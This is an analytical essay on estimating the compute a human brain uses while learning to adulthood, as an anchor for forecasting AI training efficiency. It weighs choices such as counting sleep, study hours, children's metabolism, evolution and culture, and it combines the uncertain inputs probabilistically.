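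Time without new data may help memory even when a person is awake. In experiments on "wakeful rest", people learn something and then either sit quietly or do a demanding task. Humiston, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Resting States and Memory Consolidation*, repeated an earlier experiment from their laboratory in which people rested with their eyes closed. This time the benefit was not statistically significant, but it fell within the earlier result's range of uncertainty. When they pooled ten similar studies, rest improved verbal memory by 0.38 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

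Parra, Zhang and Radvansky (2026), in *Should we all just take 10?*, combined 142 results from 51 studies. They found that rest helped patients more than healthy people and older adults more than younger ones. Many of the studies that found no significant effect had tested healthy young people. This is a problem for an estimate of how people learn in their first 32 years, which mostly concerns healthy young people. Rest experiments also have the same ambiguity as Jenkins and Dallenbach's, because the people who did not rest were doing something that could interfere with their memories.

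All these experiments measure memory rather than neural activity, so they give some reason to think that sleep contributes to learning but don't show how much of a night's brain activity goes into it. Some of the activity may be upkeep unrelated to memory. Counting all of it is still better for a comparison with AI, because a training total includes every pass through the data, useful or not. A forecaster who disagrees can exclude sleep by subtracting 0.18 OOMs, which is far less than the uncertainty in the brain rate.

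Forecasters should exclude sleep when they compare data instead of compute. Cotra estimates that GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), which would take a person about 1e11 seconds to read, or 100 lifetimes. This treats a lifetime as a billion seconds of nonstop reading, including nights and infancy. Counting only waking hours would raise the figure to 150 lifetimes, and if people read for a tenth of their waking hours, it would be 1,500. The human compute total would be the same in all three cases if a forecaster counted all the brain's activity.

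### Waking hours spent on other things

People also spend most of their waking hours on things other than study. Forethought gives this as one reason AI could learn more efficiently than a brain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a machine learning expert averages at most eight hours a day of focused learning relevant to AI research. The true figure could be much lower, because the expert also spent time on subjects such as poetry and history. They conclude that a learner who did nothing irrelevant would be at least 3 to 10 times more efficient.

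The lower figure of 3 is 24 hours divided by 8, since an AI system could study around the clock. This figure already excludes sleep, so a forecaster who removes sleep and then divides by 3 removes it twice. Eight hours is half of a 16-hour waking day, so after removing sleep the right divisor is 2, and the factor of 10 likewise becomes about 6.7.

A rough tally of a researcher's education gives an idea of where in the range of 3 to 10 the truth might be. Suppose that someone has 13 years of school at 1,200 hours a year and then eight years of university and doctoral work at 2,000 hours a year:

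- School: 13 × 1,200 = 15,600 hours
- University and doctorate: 8 × 2,000 = 16,000 hours
- Total: 31,600 hours, or about 1.1e8 seconds

This is 11% of a billion seconds, a reduction by a factor of 9, and it includes every lesson in every subject. If only 10,000 of the hours were relevant to AI research, they would come to 3.6e7 seconds, and the factor would be 28. Davidson and Houlden's factor of 10 is therefore not extreme if we count only formal, relevant study. Their factor of 3 allows for about twice as much learning outside the classroom as in it.

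There are two objections to shrinking the human total by such a factor. First, it treats the two sides of the comparison differently. Developers train language models on poetry, history and much other text of no obvious use to an AI researcher, and they count the FLOP for all of it. A forecaster who counts only a person's relevant hours would also have to remove the irrelevant text from the AI total, and nobody knows which text that is. Second, poetry and history may teach a model or a person how to read difficult arguments, which would make them relevant to AI research.

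The other objection is that the hours outside school include some of the most important learning. A small child learns that objects continue to exist when out of sight, that dropped things fall, that other people want things, and how to speak. Psychologists and AI researchers call this general understanding a world model. Later study depends on it, since a statistics textbook, for example, makes little sense to someone who doesn't know what a coin is.

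Suppose that building the world model takes 10% of the first ten years, or 3.2e7 seconds. Even if perfect teaching eliminated all later study, the total could not fall below that, so better schooling could lower it by at most 1.5 OOMs. Evolution has also had far longer to improve how infants learn to see and move than how ten-year-olds learn fractions, so the early years may already be efficient, in which case most of the waste is in the later ones.

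No measurement shows how much of the valuable learning happens early, because researchers cannot raise a person without the early years to find out what is missing. Someone who thinks the first two years matter most would leave those years as they are and expect little from better schools. Someone who gives more weight to the years from two to seven, or from the early teens to the mid-twenties, would see much more waste.

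A forecaster can allow for early childhood by counting all waking hours up to the age of six and a tenth of them afterwards:

- Birth to 6: 6 years × 2/3 awake = 4.0 years
- 6 to 32: 26 years × 2/3 awake × 1/10 learning = 1.7 years
- Total: 5.7 years, or 1.8e8 seconds

This is 0.74 OOMs below a billion seconds. Counting a tenth of waking hours throughout life would give 6.7e7 seconds, or 1.18 OOMs below, so keeping the early years nearly triples the result.

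Counting all waking hours is the simplest way to get the basic lifetime total. The small share of those hours spent studying then counts as room for AI software to improve beyond the brain, which is how Davidson and Houlden treat it. A forecaster who instead reduces the human total because people study so little should not also count this as room for improvement, since that would count it twice.

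### Whether a child's brain works at the adult rate

Multiplying one brain rate by all the seconds assumes that a child's brain computes as fast as an adult's. Nobody can measure a child's FLOP/s directly, but researchers have measured how much glucose, the brain's main fuel, different regions use at different ages, and how densely synapses fill them. Karbowski (2012), in *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains*, collected published measurements for three parts of the human cortex. Dividing each of his figures by the adult one gives:

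| Age | Frontal: glucose | Frontal: synapses | Visual: glucose | Visual: synapses | Temporal: glucose | Temporal: synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| About 1 year | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 3.5 years | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 12 years | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 15 years | 1.5 | 1.2 | no data | no data | 1.5 | 1.3 |
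| Adult | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three regions use about half the adult amount of glucose at birth, the full adult amount at about one year and twice that amount at three and a half. Other accounts of development are broadly similar. According to the review *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies*, glucose use reaches the adult level at two years and double that level at three to four, stays there until nine and then declines. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* puts the peak in synapse density at two to three years, after which the brain prunes many of its connections.

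Karbowski's main finding was that the energy used per synapse stays roughly constant as an animal grows up. This held in rats, cats, monkeys and humans, although in the human visual and temporal cortex the energy per synapse rises to two or three times its usual level between about 3.5 and 15 years of age. The finding fits the assumption behind the mechanistic estimate of the brain rate, that most of the work happens at synapses. It also means that energy use and synapse counts lead to broadly the same conclusion, that children's brains probably do more than adult brains.

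Synapse density alone could understate the difference, because the mechanistic estimate also depends on how often spikes arrive. Karbowski estimated firing rates by fitting a model of the brain's energy use to the data. For the frontal cortex, his fitted curve gives about 1.1 spikes a second at three and a half years and about 0.6 in adults. With 1.5 times as many synapses, a given volume of a child's frontal cortex would receive about 2.6 times as many spikes as an adult's. But the model infers these firing rates from glucose use, not from recordings of neurons, and it fits the frontal data much better than the data for the other two regions.

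The doubling of glucose use is an unreliable guide to computation for several reasons. The table gives glucose use per unit of tissue, and a child's brain has less tissue than an adult's until about age six. The difference in oxygen use is also smaller. The review of glucose metabolism reports that a six-year-old's brain uses only 25% more oxygen than a young adult's. This may be because children's brains use some of their glucose without oxygen, perhaps as material for growth, but *Trajectories of Brain Lactate* re-examined the question and found no support for a higher level of such use in childhood, so the glucose and oxygen measurements may simply disagree.

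Most of the children in these studies had epilepsy or suspected brain damage from a lack of oxygen or low blood sugar soon after birth. *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain* explains that researchers have rarely made these measurements in healthy children because the procedure is invasive and exposes them to radiation.

*The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that the brain accounts for about 87% of the body's resting energy use in a newborn, 44% at five years and 20% to 25% in an adult. The newborn's share is high because the rest of its body is so small. It doesn't mean that a newborn's brain does four times as much as an adult's, and each gram of a newborn's cortex uses less glucose than a gram of an adult's.

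To see how much all this could matter, suppose that computation follows glucose use. Let a child's brain work at the adult rate until three, at twice that rate from three to nine, and then slow down steadily to the adult rate at 18:

- Birth to 3: 3 years × 1 = 3 adult years
- 3 to 9: 6 years × 2 = 12 adult years
- 9 to 18: 9 years × 1.5 on average = 13.5 adult years
- Total: 28.5 adult years in 18 calendar years

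The first 32 years of life would then contain as much computation as 42.5 adult years, which raises the total by 33%, or 0.12 OOMs. If the extra activity were only 25%, as the oxygen measurement suggests, the total would rise by 0.03 OOMs. Assuming a constant adult rate is therefore accurate enough for a count that runs to about age 30.

The adjustment matters slightly more for a forecaster who stops at 18, because nearly all of the extra activity happens before then. On the glucose figures, 18 years of childhood would contain 9.0e8 adult seconds, almost as many as Cotra's billion, so most of the reduction from choosing the earlier end point would disappear.

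### How far each choice moves the total

The multipliers below all apply to the standard total of 1e24 FLOP, with the brain rate held at 1e15 FLOP/s.

| Choice | Multiplier | Change in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Start at conception | 1.02 | +0.01 |
| Stop at 25 | 0.79 | −0.10 |
| Stop at 18 | 0.57 | −0.25 |
| Stop at 15 | 0.47 | −0.32 |
| Leave out eight hours of sleep a day | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| Count eight hours of learning a day | 0.33 | −0.48 |
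| Count all waking hours to 6, then a tenth of them up to 32 | 0.18 | −0.74 |
| Count a tenth of all hours | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| Count a tenth of waking hours | 0.07 | −1.18 |
| Adjust for children's energy use, up to 32 | 1.08 to 1.33 | +0.03 to +0.12 |

The multiplier of 0.18 holds only for a life counted up to age 32. With an end point of 18, the same rule gives 4.0 + 0.8 = 4.8 years, or 0.15 of the standard total. The multipliers in the other four rows on sleep and learning work with any end point, but only one can be applied at a time because the three on learning already exclude sleep. The lowest combination that still describes a competent adult counts a tenth of waking hours up to age 18. That gives 5.7e8 × 0.67 × 0.1 = 3.8e7 seconds, or 3.8e22 FLOP, about 1.4 OOMs below the standard total.

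## Deciding whether evolution and culture belong in the total

A newborn's brain already has a layout that natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce. If that selection was a kind of training, a person's 30 years of learning are only its last stage, like briefly fine-tuning a trained model for a new task. The figure of 1e24 FLOP, which counts only from birth, would then leave out almost all of the compute and make human learning look far more efficient than it is.

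### The case for counting evolution

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome rather than acquired through clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Zador doubts that any learning algorithm could achieve so much in so little time. Related species of deer mice also dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

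He accepts that humans are an outlier, since they probably spend more time learning than any other animal. But babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see one. Children also learn from very few labelled examples. One AI system that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than 1e7 labelled examples, and a child would need an answer every three seconds, day and night, to get that many in a year.

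Cotra also thinks babies may have "baked-in priors", or built-in expectations that make some things easier to learn. Her examples are expectations about what faces look like, how human languages are structured, how edges separate one object from another, and how objects move.

She estimated how much computation evolution would add by multiplying three numbers:

- Time since the first animals with neurons: 6e8 years, or roughly 1e16 seconds
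- Animals alive at any moment: 1e21
- Computation in each animal's nervous system: 1e4 FLOP/s
- Total: 1e16 × 1e21 × 1e4 = 1e41 FLOP

The last two inputs describe nematodes, tiny worms of which 1e20 to 1e22 are alive today. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses. Today's 7 billion people would add 7e24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms' 1e25, but humans didn't exist for most of the period. Cotra spent less time on this estimate than on her others. It leaves out everything before true neurons evolved. It may also overstate the compute researchers would need, because they could use smaller populations or a less noisy test of success than survival.

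The result is 17 OOMs above the lifetime total, mostly because there were so many animals. A single line of descent from parent to child, at 1e4 FLOP/s for 1e16 seconds, would total only 1e20 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of one human lifetime. Later ancestors had larger brains, but even if every ancestor had run at the full human rate, the line would total only 1e31 FLOP. The rest of the 1e41 FLOP took place in other animals living at the same time, many of which died without offspring, so in this respect evolution is more like a large programme of experiments than one long training run.

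### Whether the genome is more like code or trained weights

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the genome to the code a developer writes to train a model. Learning during a lifetime corresponds to running that code, and an adult's way of thinking corresponds to the trained model. The comparison leaves out evolution because engineers write the code instead. If Byrnes is right, adding evolution to the human total is like adding the work of writing the software to the FLOP of a training run.

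The small size of the genome supports this comparison, although Byrnes mentions it only in passing. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values (two bits), so it holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, so even at one bit per synapse the genome could not list all their strengths. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that specifying every connection in the human cortex would take at least 1e15 bits, which is 5 to 6 OOMs more than the genome holds. The worm *C. elegans*, however, could in principle inherit its whole wiring diagram, because specifying the connections among its 302 neurons takes at most about 9e4 bits and its genome has room for 2e8.

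Byrnes later added a correction that the number of synapses is not the amount of information they store. For example, a hundred trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing. He thinks almost all of a person's knowledge must still come from learning, even on very cautious assumptions, but he does not calculate the figure.

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, revised in January 2026, Byrnes goes further and proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and cerebellum, is useless to the animal until that tissue has learned something. The genome supplies these parts with a learning rule, a large-scale wiring plan and settings such as how fast each area learns. The brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth and control whatever a newborn can already do. They have their own circuits for vision and movement, so a newborn's interest in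 faces doesn't necessarily mean that its cortex is already trained.

Some of his evidence concerns the cerebellum, which has about 50 billion granule cells. Even if the entire genome described only their connections, it would have about 0.12 bits per cell. The exact wiring is therefore probably random, and other cells can use random signals only by learning what they mean. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of a similar structure.

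Evidence from young babies is harder to interpret. A three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds, so an ability that appears at that age could be learned. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, since newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, believe that the cortex contains inborn modules for particular tasks and would reject Byrnes's account. Byrnes is unsure how many neuroscientists agree with him, because few discuss the question in these terms.

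### How much a small genome can be worth

The genome's size limits how much information it can store, but a small amount can save a great deal of learning. Byrnes imagines a bird born with a sense of what a good song sounds like but no knowledge of how to sing it. The bird still has to learn by trial and error, but without that sense it would not know which attempts to repeat. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a similar idea that its author proposed in 2016. Evolution may have built many specific cost functions, or measures of error that a learner tries to reduce, and each might train a different part of the cortex in what the animal needs to know.

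Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much of a neural network's ability can fit into a much smaller description. They used a network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers, called weights, that learns to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, 322 times smaller, acted as a "genome" that generated all of the large network's starting weights. With these weights, the large network recognised 94% of digits before any training, compared with 10% from random weights and about 98% after full training. With a genome 1,038 times smaller than the large network, it recognised 79% before training.

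Even a crude inheritance helped the network learn. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, which kept their overall distribution but removed the wiring pattern, the network started at chance but learned much faster than usual.

These results weaken any argument that the genome is too small to matter. They don't show that a genome could hold a trained human cortex. That would need compression by a factor of 100,000 or more, and accuracy was already falling at a factor of 1,038. The inherited weights were also specific to their task. Networks that started with a genome for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than those that started from random weights, although the researchers found benefits for new tasks when they used more complex problems.

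Finding the small genome also took a lot of computation relative to its size. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to its weights, used the small one to restart the large one, and repeated the cycle many times. A prior that takes up a few kilobytes can therefore take a lot of computation to produce, and you cannot tell how much from the genome's size. All placental mammals, including mice, have genomes of about the same size.

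### The cost of a run and the cost of discovery

Forecasters can resolve much of the disagreement by stating which compute the total is meant to cover. When developers report that a model took 1e26 FLOP to train, they count only the final run and leave out the experiments that led to its design, the failed models before it and decades of earlier research. A human total that includes evolution is therefore not comparable with that number.

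| Human learning | AI counterpart | Part of the cost of one run? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Researchers' experiments and abandoned designs | No |
| The genome | Code for the network and its learning rule | No |
| Learning from birth to adulthood | The final training run | Yes |
| Producing books, lessons and other culture | Producing the training data | No |

The size of the genome matters to the calculation because the second row would be wrong if the genome contained something like trained weights. A developer who starts from an existing model should include that model's training in the total, and the same would apply to a brain that started out trained.

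The inborn priors Cotra describes can count as part of either discovery or training. She suggests that researchers might find out by trial and error how to build them into an AI system, which is discovery work they do only once. Or the system might catch up by doing some extra learning at the start of every training run, which is one of her reasons for setting the training requirement above the lifetime total.

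The resources needed to discover the algorithm matter for predicting when anyone will have it. Cotra doubted the lifetime anchor partly because companies could already afford a run of that size in 2020 and had not produced transformative AI. Byrnes replies in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that nobody can run an algorithm before it is invented. On his view, a run takes 1e24 FLOP once the algorithm is known. He expects developers would then need as few as one or two full-length runs, plus many small studies, as he believes happened with GPT-3.

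The estimated compute needed for discovery depends on how people search. Repeating evolution would take 1e41 FLOP. Cotra's "genome anchor" takes less, and assumes that researchers search for something as compact as a genome. If they need one trial for each of the genome's 750 million bytes, and each trial runs a brain-sized model at 1e16 FLOP/s for five years of experience, the search takes about 1.2e33 FLOP. Cotra's fuller calculation has a median of 3e33 FLOP.

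She was sceptical of this too. By the same reasoning, a search for a mouse-sized learner, using one-hour trials, would take 2.7e23 FLOP and cost about $2.25 million in 2020. She thought a model of that size might learn new video games as well as a person, yet nobody had produced one that did, despite various attempts. Either the search was harder than the size of the genome suggests, or researchers had not yet found a good way to set it up.

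Byrnes thinks people will design the algorithm themselves rather than leave it to an automated search, much as the Wright brothers designed an aircraft using ideas from soaring birds. Automated search works well for a program that is quick to run but too complicated to write by hand, such as an image classifier. A learning algorithm is simple enough to write by hand because it rests on a few general principles, such as that things seen before are likely to appear again, but testing one properly could take weeks or months. A search that slow would gain only dozens of bits of information, enough to adjust some settings in a design that people had already worked out.

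This is a reasonable argument against using 1e41 as the compute needed for discovery, since researchers can reason about a design and look up some answers in neuroscience, but it doesn't show that the amount needed is small. Byrnes acknowledges that someone could think people aren't clever enough to design such an algorithm, and one of his own examples of ordinary engineering, artificial photosynthesis, is a problem researchers are still working on.

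### What people inherit from earlier generations

A person who learns calculus at 17 is using work that took mathematicians centuries. Earlier generations also decided which ideas were worth keeping, put them in a sensible order and wrote the exercises. None of this work is in the lifetime total, which includes only the computation done by the student's brain.

The omitted computation is large. At Cotra's figures, the people alive today perform 7e24 FLOP every second, about seven times the total for one human lifetime. A century at that rate is about 2e34 FLOP. Most of that computation added nothing to what textbooks teach, so this is a very loose upper estimate of the computation behind a century of culture.

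AI models learn from the same books, articles and code as people do, and their training totals don't include the thinking of the people who wrote them. Leaving culture out of both totals is therefore consistent. Byrnes points out that early humans had little reason to share ideas if nobody was listening, or to listen if nobody was sharing, and that AI developers avoid this problem.

However, a child receives a small selection of human culture, often from a teacher who notices mistakes, while a language model receives an enormous amount of text of very uneven quality. The model may need some of its extra compute because its material is poorer. Better selection would reduce that need, and because "software" in this analysis includes training data, the reduction counts toward the estimated room for software improvement.

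People also learn by handling objects and working alongside others, and written material conveys only part of what they learn this way. Byrnes expects books, videos and virtual environments to be enough for AI, with a little real-world practice at the end. If he is wrong, AI has inherited less than a person has, and some of the gap will be hard to close with software alone.

Text written by other AI models should be treated the same way. A developer can train a new model on an older model's answers without counting the compute used to train the older one, just as nobody adds a teacher's education to a pupil's. The new model may then look very efficient, but the developer could not have trained it with so little compute without the older one.

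### What each choice does to the headroom

The table uses the standard lifetime total and 1e29 FLOP for GPT-6. The second row is for a hypothetical learner who has no inborn priors and needs ten extra lifetimes of computation to make up for them. The ten is only illustrative, as nobody has measured the real number. If the priors were worth just two years of learning, the human total would rise by 0.03 OOMs.

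| What the forecaster counts | Human total | AI total | Gap in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 1e24 | 1e29 | 5 |
| Learning, plus ten lifetimes for inborn priors | 1.1e25 | 1e29 | 4 |
| Evolution on the human side only | 1e41 | 1e29 | −12 |
| Evolution on both sides | 1e41 | 1e41 | 0 |
| A century of culture on both sides | 2e34 | 2e34 | 0 |

A gap of −12 OOMs would mean that AI training was already a trillion times as efficient as human learning. But evolution also produced the engineers who build AI, so it is part of the history of both human learning and AI training. Adding it to both sides gives a gap of zero, because 1e41 is so large that the difference between 1e24 and 1e29 becomes negligible. Adding culture to both sides also gives zero. Neither result is evidence that AI software has no room to improve, since a baby with a human genome still learns with about 1e24 FLOP.

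The choice between the first two rows depends on whether AI developers can write the priors into the software themselves. If they can, AI could in principle learn with as little compute as a baby does, and the gap of 5 OOMs is the right one. If they can't, every model has to learn in training what a baby gets from its genes, and the usable gap is closer to 4 OOMs.

The difficulty of discovering the brain's priors affects the headroom because effective limits depend on what is practical. A company that trained ASARA in three months, using the 1e28 FLOP that Forethought assumes, could perform 4e28 FLOP a year with the same chips. At that rate, the 3e33 FLOP of Cotra's genome anchor would take 75,000 years, and repeating evolution would take 2.5 trillion years. If finding the priors required a search on either scale, they would be out of reach during a software intelligence explosion. If finding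 them only requires difficult research, they remain within the limits, and a forecaster should allow for the difficulty by assuming lower returns to software R&D.

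## Combining the inputs into a total and a range

A lifetime total that leaves out evolution and culture has two inputs, the brain's compute rate and the seconds of learning. Defensible choices for these inputs give totals from about 1e21 to 1e27 FLOP, a range of six OOMs. The upper end is harder to justify than the lower.

### Where 1e21 and 1e27 come from

The low end uses the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain rate and counts only part of a childhood:

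- 18 years: 5.7e8 seconds
- Awake for two-thirds of them: 3.8e8 seconds
- Learning for a third of the waking time: 1.3e8 seconds
- Total at 1e13 FLOP/s: 1.3e21 FLOP

Counting a tenth of the waking hours instead of a third would give 3.8e20 FLOP, so 1e21 is a rounded low figure and not an absolute minimum. The middle of the range is the standard estimate of 1e24 FLOP, which is 1e15 FLOP/s times 1e9 seconds.

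At the top of the range, a total of 1e27 FLOP requires a brain rate of 1e18 FLOP/s over a billion seconds. Carlsmith's highest mechanistic figure is 1e17 FLOP/s, which gives only 1e26 FLOP. Counting more hours can't make up the missing OOM because a billion seconds already includes every hour up to age 32, and allowing for the greater activity of children's brains would add at most 0.12 OOMs.

Sandberg and Bostrom's work on brain emulation is one source for such a rate. AI Impacts (2015) lists their estimates for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop considered most plausible: 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 FLOP/s. These come to 1e27, 1e31 and 1e34 FLOP over a billion seconds. Emulating a brain can take far more compute than matching its abilities, so even the lowest of the three is a cautiously high estimate of the brain rate.

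The other way to reach 1e18 FLOP/s is to count operations for synapses even when they are idle. A brain with 1e15 synapses, each updated 1,000 times a second at one FLOP per update, would need 1e18 FLOP/s. This estimate combines the highest commonly used synapse count with a very fast update rate, so the lifetime total of 1e27 FLOP is best read as a generous upper limit.

### Published totals

The four sources in the table below that state a lifetime total all put it at 1e24 FLOP, and the three that show their inputs all use 1e15 FLOP/s, so they are mostly repeating one estimate. Cotra multiplied a probability distribution for the brain rate by a fixed 1e9 seconds, so all the spread in her human total comes from the rate. Davidson and Houlden give a range for the gap between human learning and AI training, but only a single figure for the human total. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress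 Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives 1e24 without inputs or a range. Estimates posted on online forums vary more. They include a total of 1e25, based on a brain rate of about 1e16 FLOP/s, and a range of 1e23 to 1e25.

Other work uses an estimate of the brain's computing rate without turning it into a lifetime total. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s as a benchmark for how much computing a human-like mind might take. *GATE* (2025), the paper on Epoch AI's model of automation, starts from the same figure and converts it to about 3e22 FLOP a year. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) uses Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s to work out what size of neural network could match one second of brain activity. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which expresses a civilisation's computing power in "brain-equivalents", uses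 1e16 FLOP/s as its main estimate, with a range of 1e15 to 1e17.

The table multiplies these rates by 1e9 seconds where the source does not give a total of its own.

| Source | Brain rate in FLOP/s | Seconds | Lifetime total in FLOP | Does the source state the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1e15, with a distribution around it | 1e9 (32 years) | 1e24 | Yes |
| Byrnes | 1e15 | 1e9 (30 years, rounded) | 1e24 | Yes |
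| Davidson and Houlden | 1e15 | 1e9 (30 years, rounded) | 1e24 | Yes |
| Forethought, *How Far Can AI Progress* | Not given | Not given | 1e24 | Yes |
| *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* | 1e15 | None | 1e24 | No |
| *GATE* | 1e15 | None | 1e24 | No |
| *Fermi estimate of future training runs* | 1e13 to 1e17 | None | 1e22 to 1e26 | No |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 1e16 (1e15 to 1e17) | None | 1e25 (1e24 to 1e26) | No |
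| Sandberg and Bostrom, lowest of three, in AI Impacts | 1e18 | None | 1e27 | No |

The range of 1e21 to 1e27 for the lifetime total combines estimates from different sources, and no single source in the table states it. The low end uses Carlsmith's lowest rate and a short count of hours, while the high end uses an emulation rate. The range is only as credible as these choices, so anyone who quotes it should explain how it was put together.

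The brain rate is also unsettled. The central figures in the two 2026 papers differ by a factor of ten, and the low end of the range in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* is the central figure in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*. That range excludes the lower half of Carlsmith's, although Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower figure more persuasive than those for a higher one.

### Why multiplying the extremes overstates the spread

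Suppose a forecaster has a 90% range for each of three inputs, with a 5% chance that the true value lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above. If the inputs are unrelated, multiplying the low ends of the three ranges gives a number well below the bottom of a 90% range for the total. The chance that all three inputs are at or below their low ends is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. A low value for one input will usually go with middling or high values for the others, so the errors partly cancel.

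This argument depends on the inputs being independent. That is a reasonable assumption for human learning, since a higher estimate of the brain's speed doesn't change the estimate of how long childhood lasts. The inputs to AI training are not independent. In Cotra's main model, a network that uses more FLOP per second also has more parameters and needs more data, so raising its FLOP per second by one OOM raises its training compute by about two.

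The number of hours counted and the share of them spent learning may be slightly negatively correlated. A forecaster who stops counting at 18 counts mostly school years, when people spend a larger share of their time studying. The higher share would then partly offset the lower count, which would narrow the range a little further.

### Combining the inputs as probabilities

The calculation is easiest in powers of ten, because multiplying the inputs then becomes adding their logarithms. If each input is log-normal, its logarithm follows a bell curve, so an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. An input's half-width is half the width of its 90% interval, in orders of magnitude (OOMs). If the inputs are also independent, the logarithms of their medians add up to the logarithm of the total's median, and the squares of their half-widths add up to the square of the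 total's half-width.

| Input | 90% interval | Median | Half-width | Half-width squared | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain rate in FLOP/s | 1e13 to 1e17 | 1e15 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 93% |
| Seconds | 3.8e8 to 1e9 | 6.2e8 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1% |
| Share of them spent learning | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Lifetime total in FLOP | 2e21 to 2e25 | 2e23 | 2.07 | 4.29 | 100% |

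The lower figure for seconds is the waking part of 18 years, and the upper one is every hour up to age 32. The total follows in two steps:

- Median: 15 + 8.79 − 0.50 = 23.29, and 10 to the power 23.29 is about 2e23 FLOP
- Half-width: √(2.00² + 0.21² + 0.50²) = 2.07 OOMs, or a factor of about 120 either way

The 90% interval is about 4.1 OOMs wide. Multiplying all the low values gives 3.8e20 FLOP and multiplying all the high values gives 1e26 FLOP, a range of 5.4 OOMs. Under these assumptions, this wider range would contain the true total about 97% of the time, so calling it a 90% range would overstate the uncertainty.

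The median is 0.7 OOMs below the usual estimate of 1e24 FLOP, although both use the same central value for the brain's compute rate. About 0.5 OOMs of the difference come from the share of time spent learning, and 0.2 from counting fewer seconds. A forecaster who already counts the small share of time people spend studying as room for improvement beyond the brain should leave out the row for that share. The median then becomes 6e23 FLOP and the interval about 6e21 to 6e25.

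A forecaster should also use the median of this distribution rather than the average. The average is about 1.3e25 FLOP, 67 times the median, because a few very high totals raise it. The gap to AI training depends on the logarithm of the total, and the average logarithm corresponds to the median.

All these intervals are illustrative, since nobody has shown that each input has a 90% chance of lying in its range. The interval for the brain rate matters most, and there are arguments both for widening and for narrowing it.

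This range may be too wide because the mechanistic estimate behind it comes from multiplying the low values together and the high values together. If the ranges for the number of synapses, the firing rate and the FLOP per spike were independent 90% intervals, combining them as independent quantities would give a brain rate of about 6e13 to 2e16 FLOP/s, a range of 2.4 OOMs instead of 4. The interval for the lifetime total would shrink to about 9e21 to 4e24 FLOP.

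However, this narrower interval assumes that counting synapses and spikes is the right way to estimate the brain's compute. If processing in the dendrites needed most of the compute, for example, the true figure could lie far outside the interval. Carlsmith allowed up to a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s, while the log-normal curve in the table puts that chance at less than one in a million. He may have had a chance much smaller than 10% in mind, but a curve fitted to the mechanistic range clearly leaves out some of his doubt. Keeping 1e13 to 1e17 as the interval is a compromise between these two considerations.

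It is also unclear what a probability for the brain rate refers to, because the figures in Carlsmith's summary for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) only have to be "big enough". The interval makes sense for a narrower quantity, such as the minimum speed needed for software that works roughly as a brain does.

### How much each input matters

Variance, a measure of spread, adds up across independent inputs, so it shows how much of the uncertainty comes from each. The brain rate contributes about 93% of the variance. If forecasters agreed on exactly which hours to count, the 90% interval for the total would narrow only from 4.1 to 4.0 OOMs. If they still disagreed about the hours but could narrow the brain rate to between 1e14 and 1e16 FLOP/s, the interval would shrink to 2.3 OOMs.

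Whether to count sleep and at what age to stop counting therefore make little difference for now. Leaving out sleep lowers the total by 0.18 OOMs, less than a tenth of the half-width of the range for the brain's compute rate. The hours would matter as much as the rate only once neuroscientists had narrowed the rate to a range of about one OOM. Until then, a forecaster can choose a reasonable convention for the hours and focus on estimating the brain's rate.

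These shares of the variance can mislead, because an input entered as a single number adds nothing to the variance, however wrong it is. This happened in Cotra's forecast of transformative AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective written in 2026, traces most of the forecast's error to one input, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. She assumed progress of about 30% a year, while later data from Epoch AI suggest about 200%. With some smaller errors in the same direction, this led her model to imply that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold.

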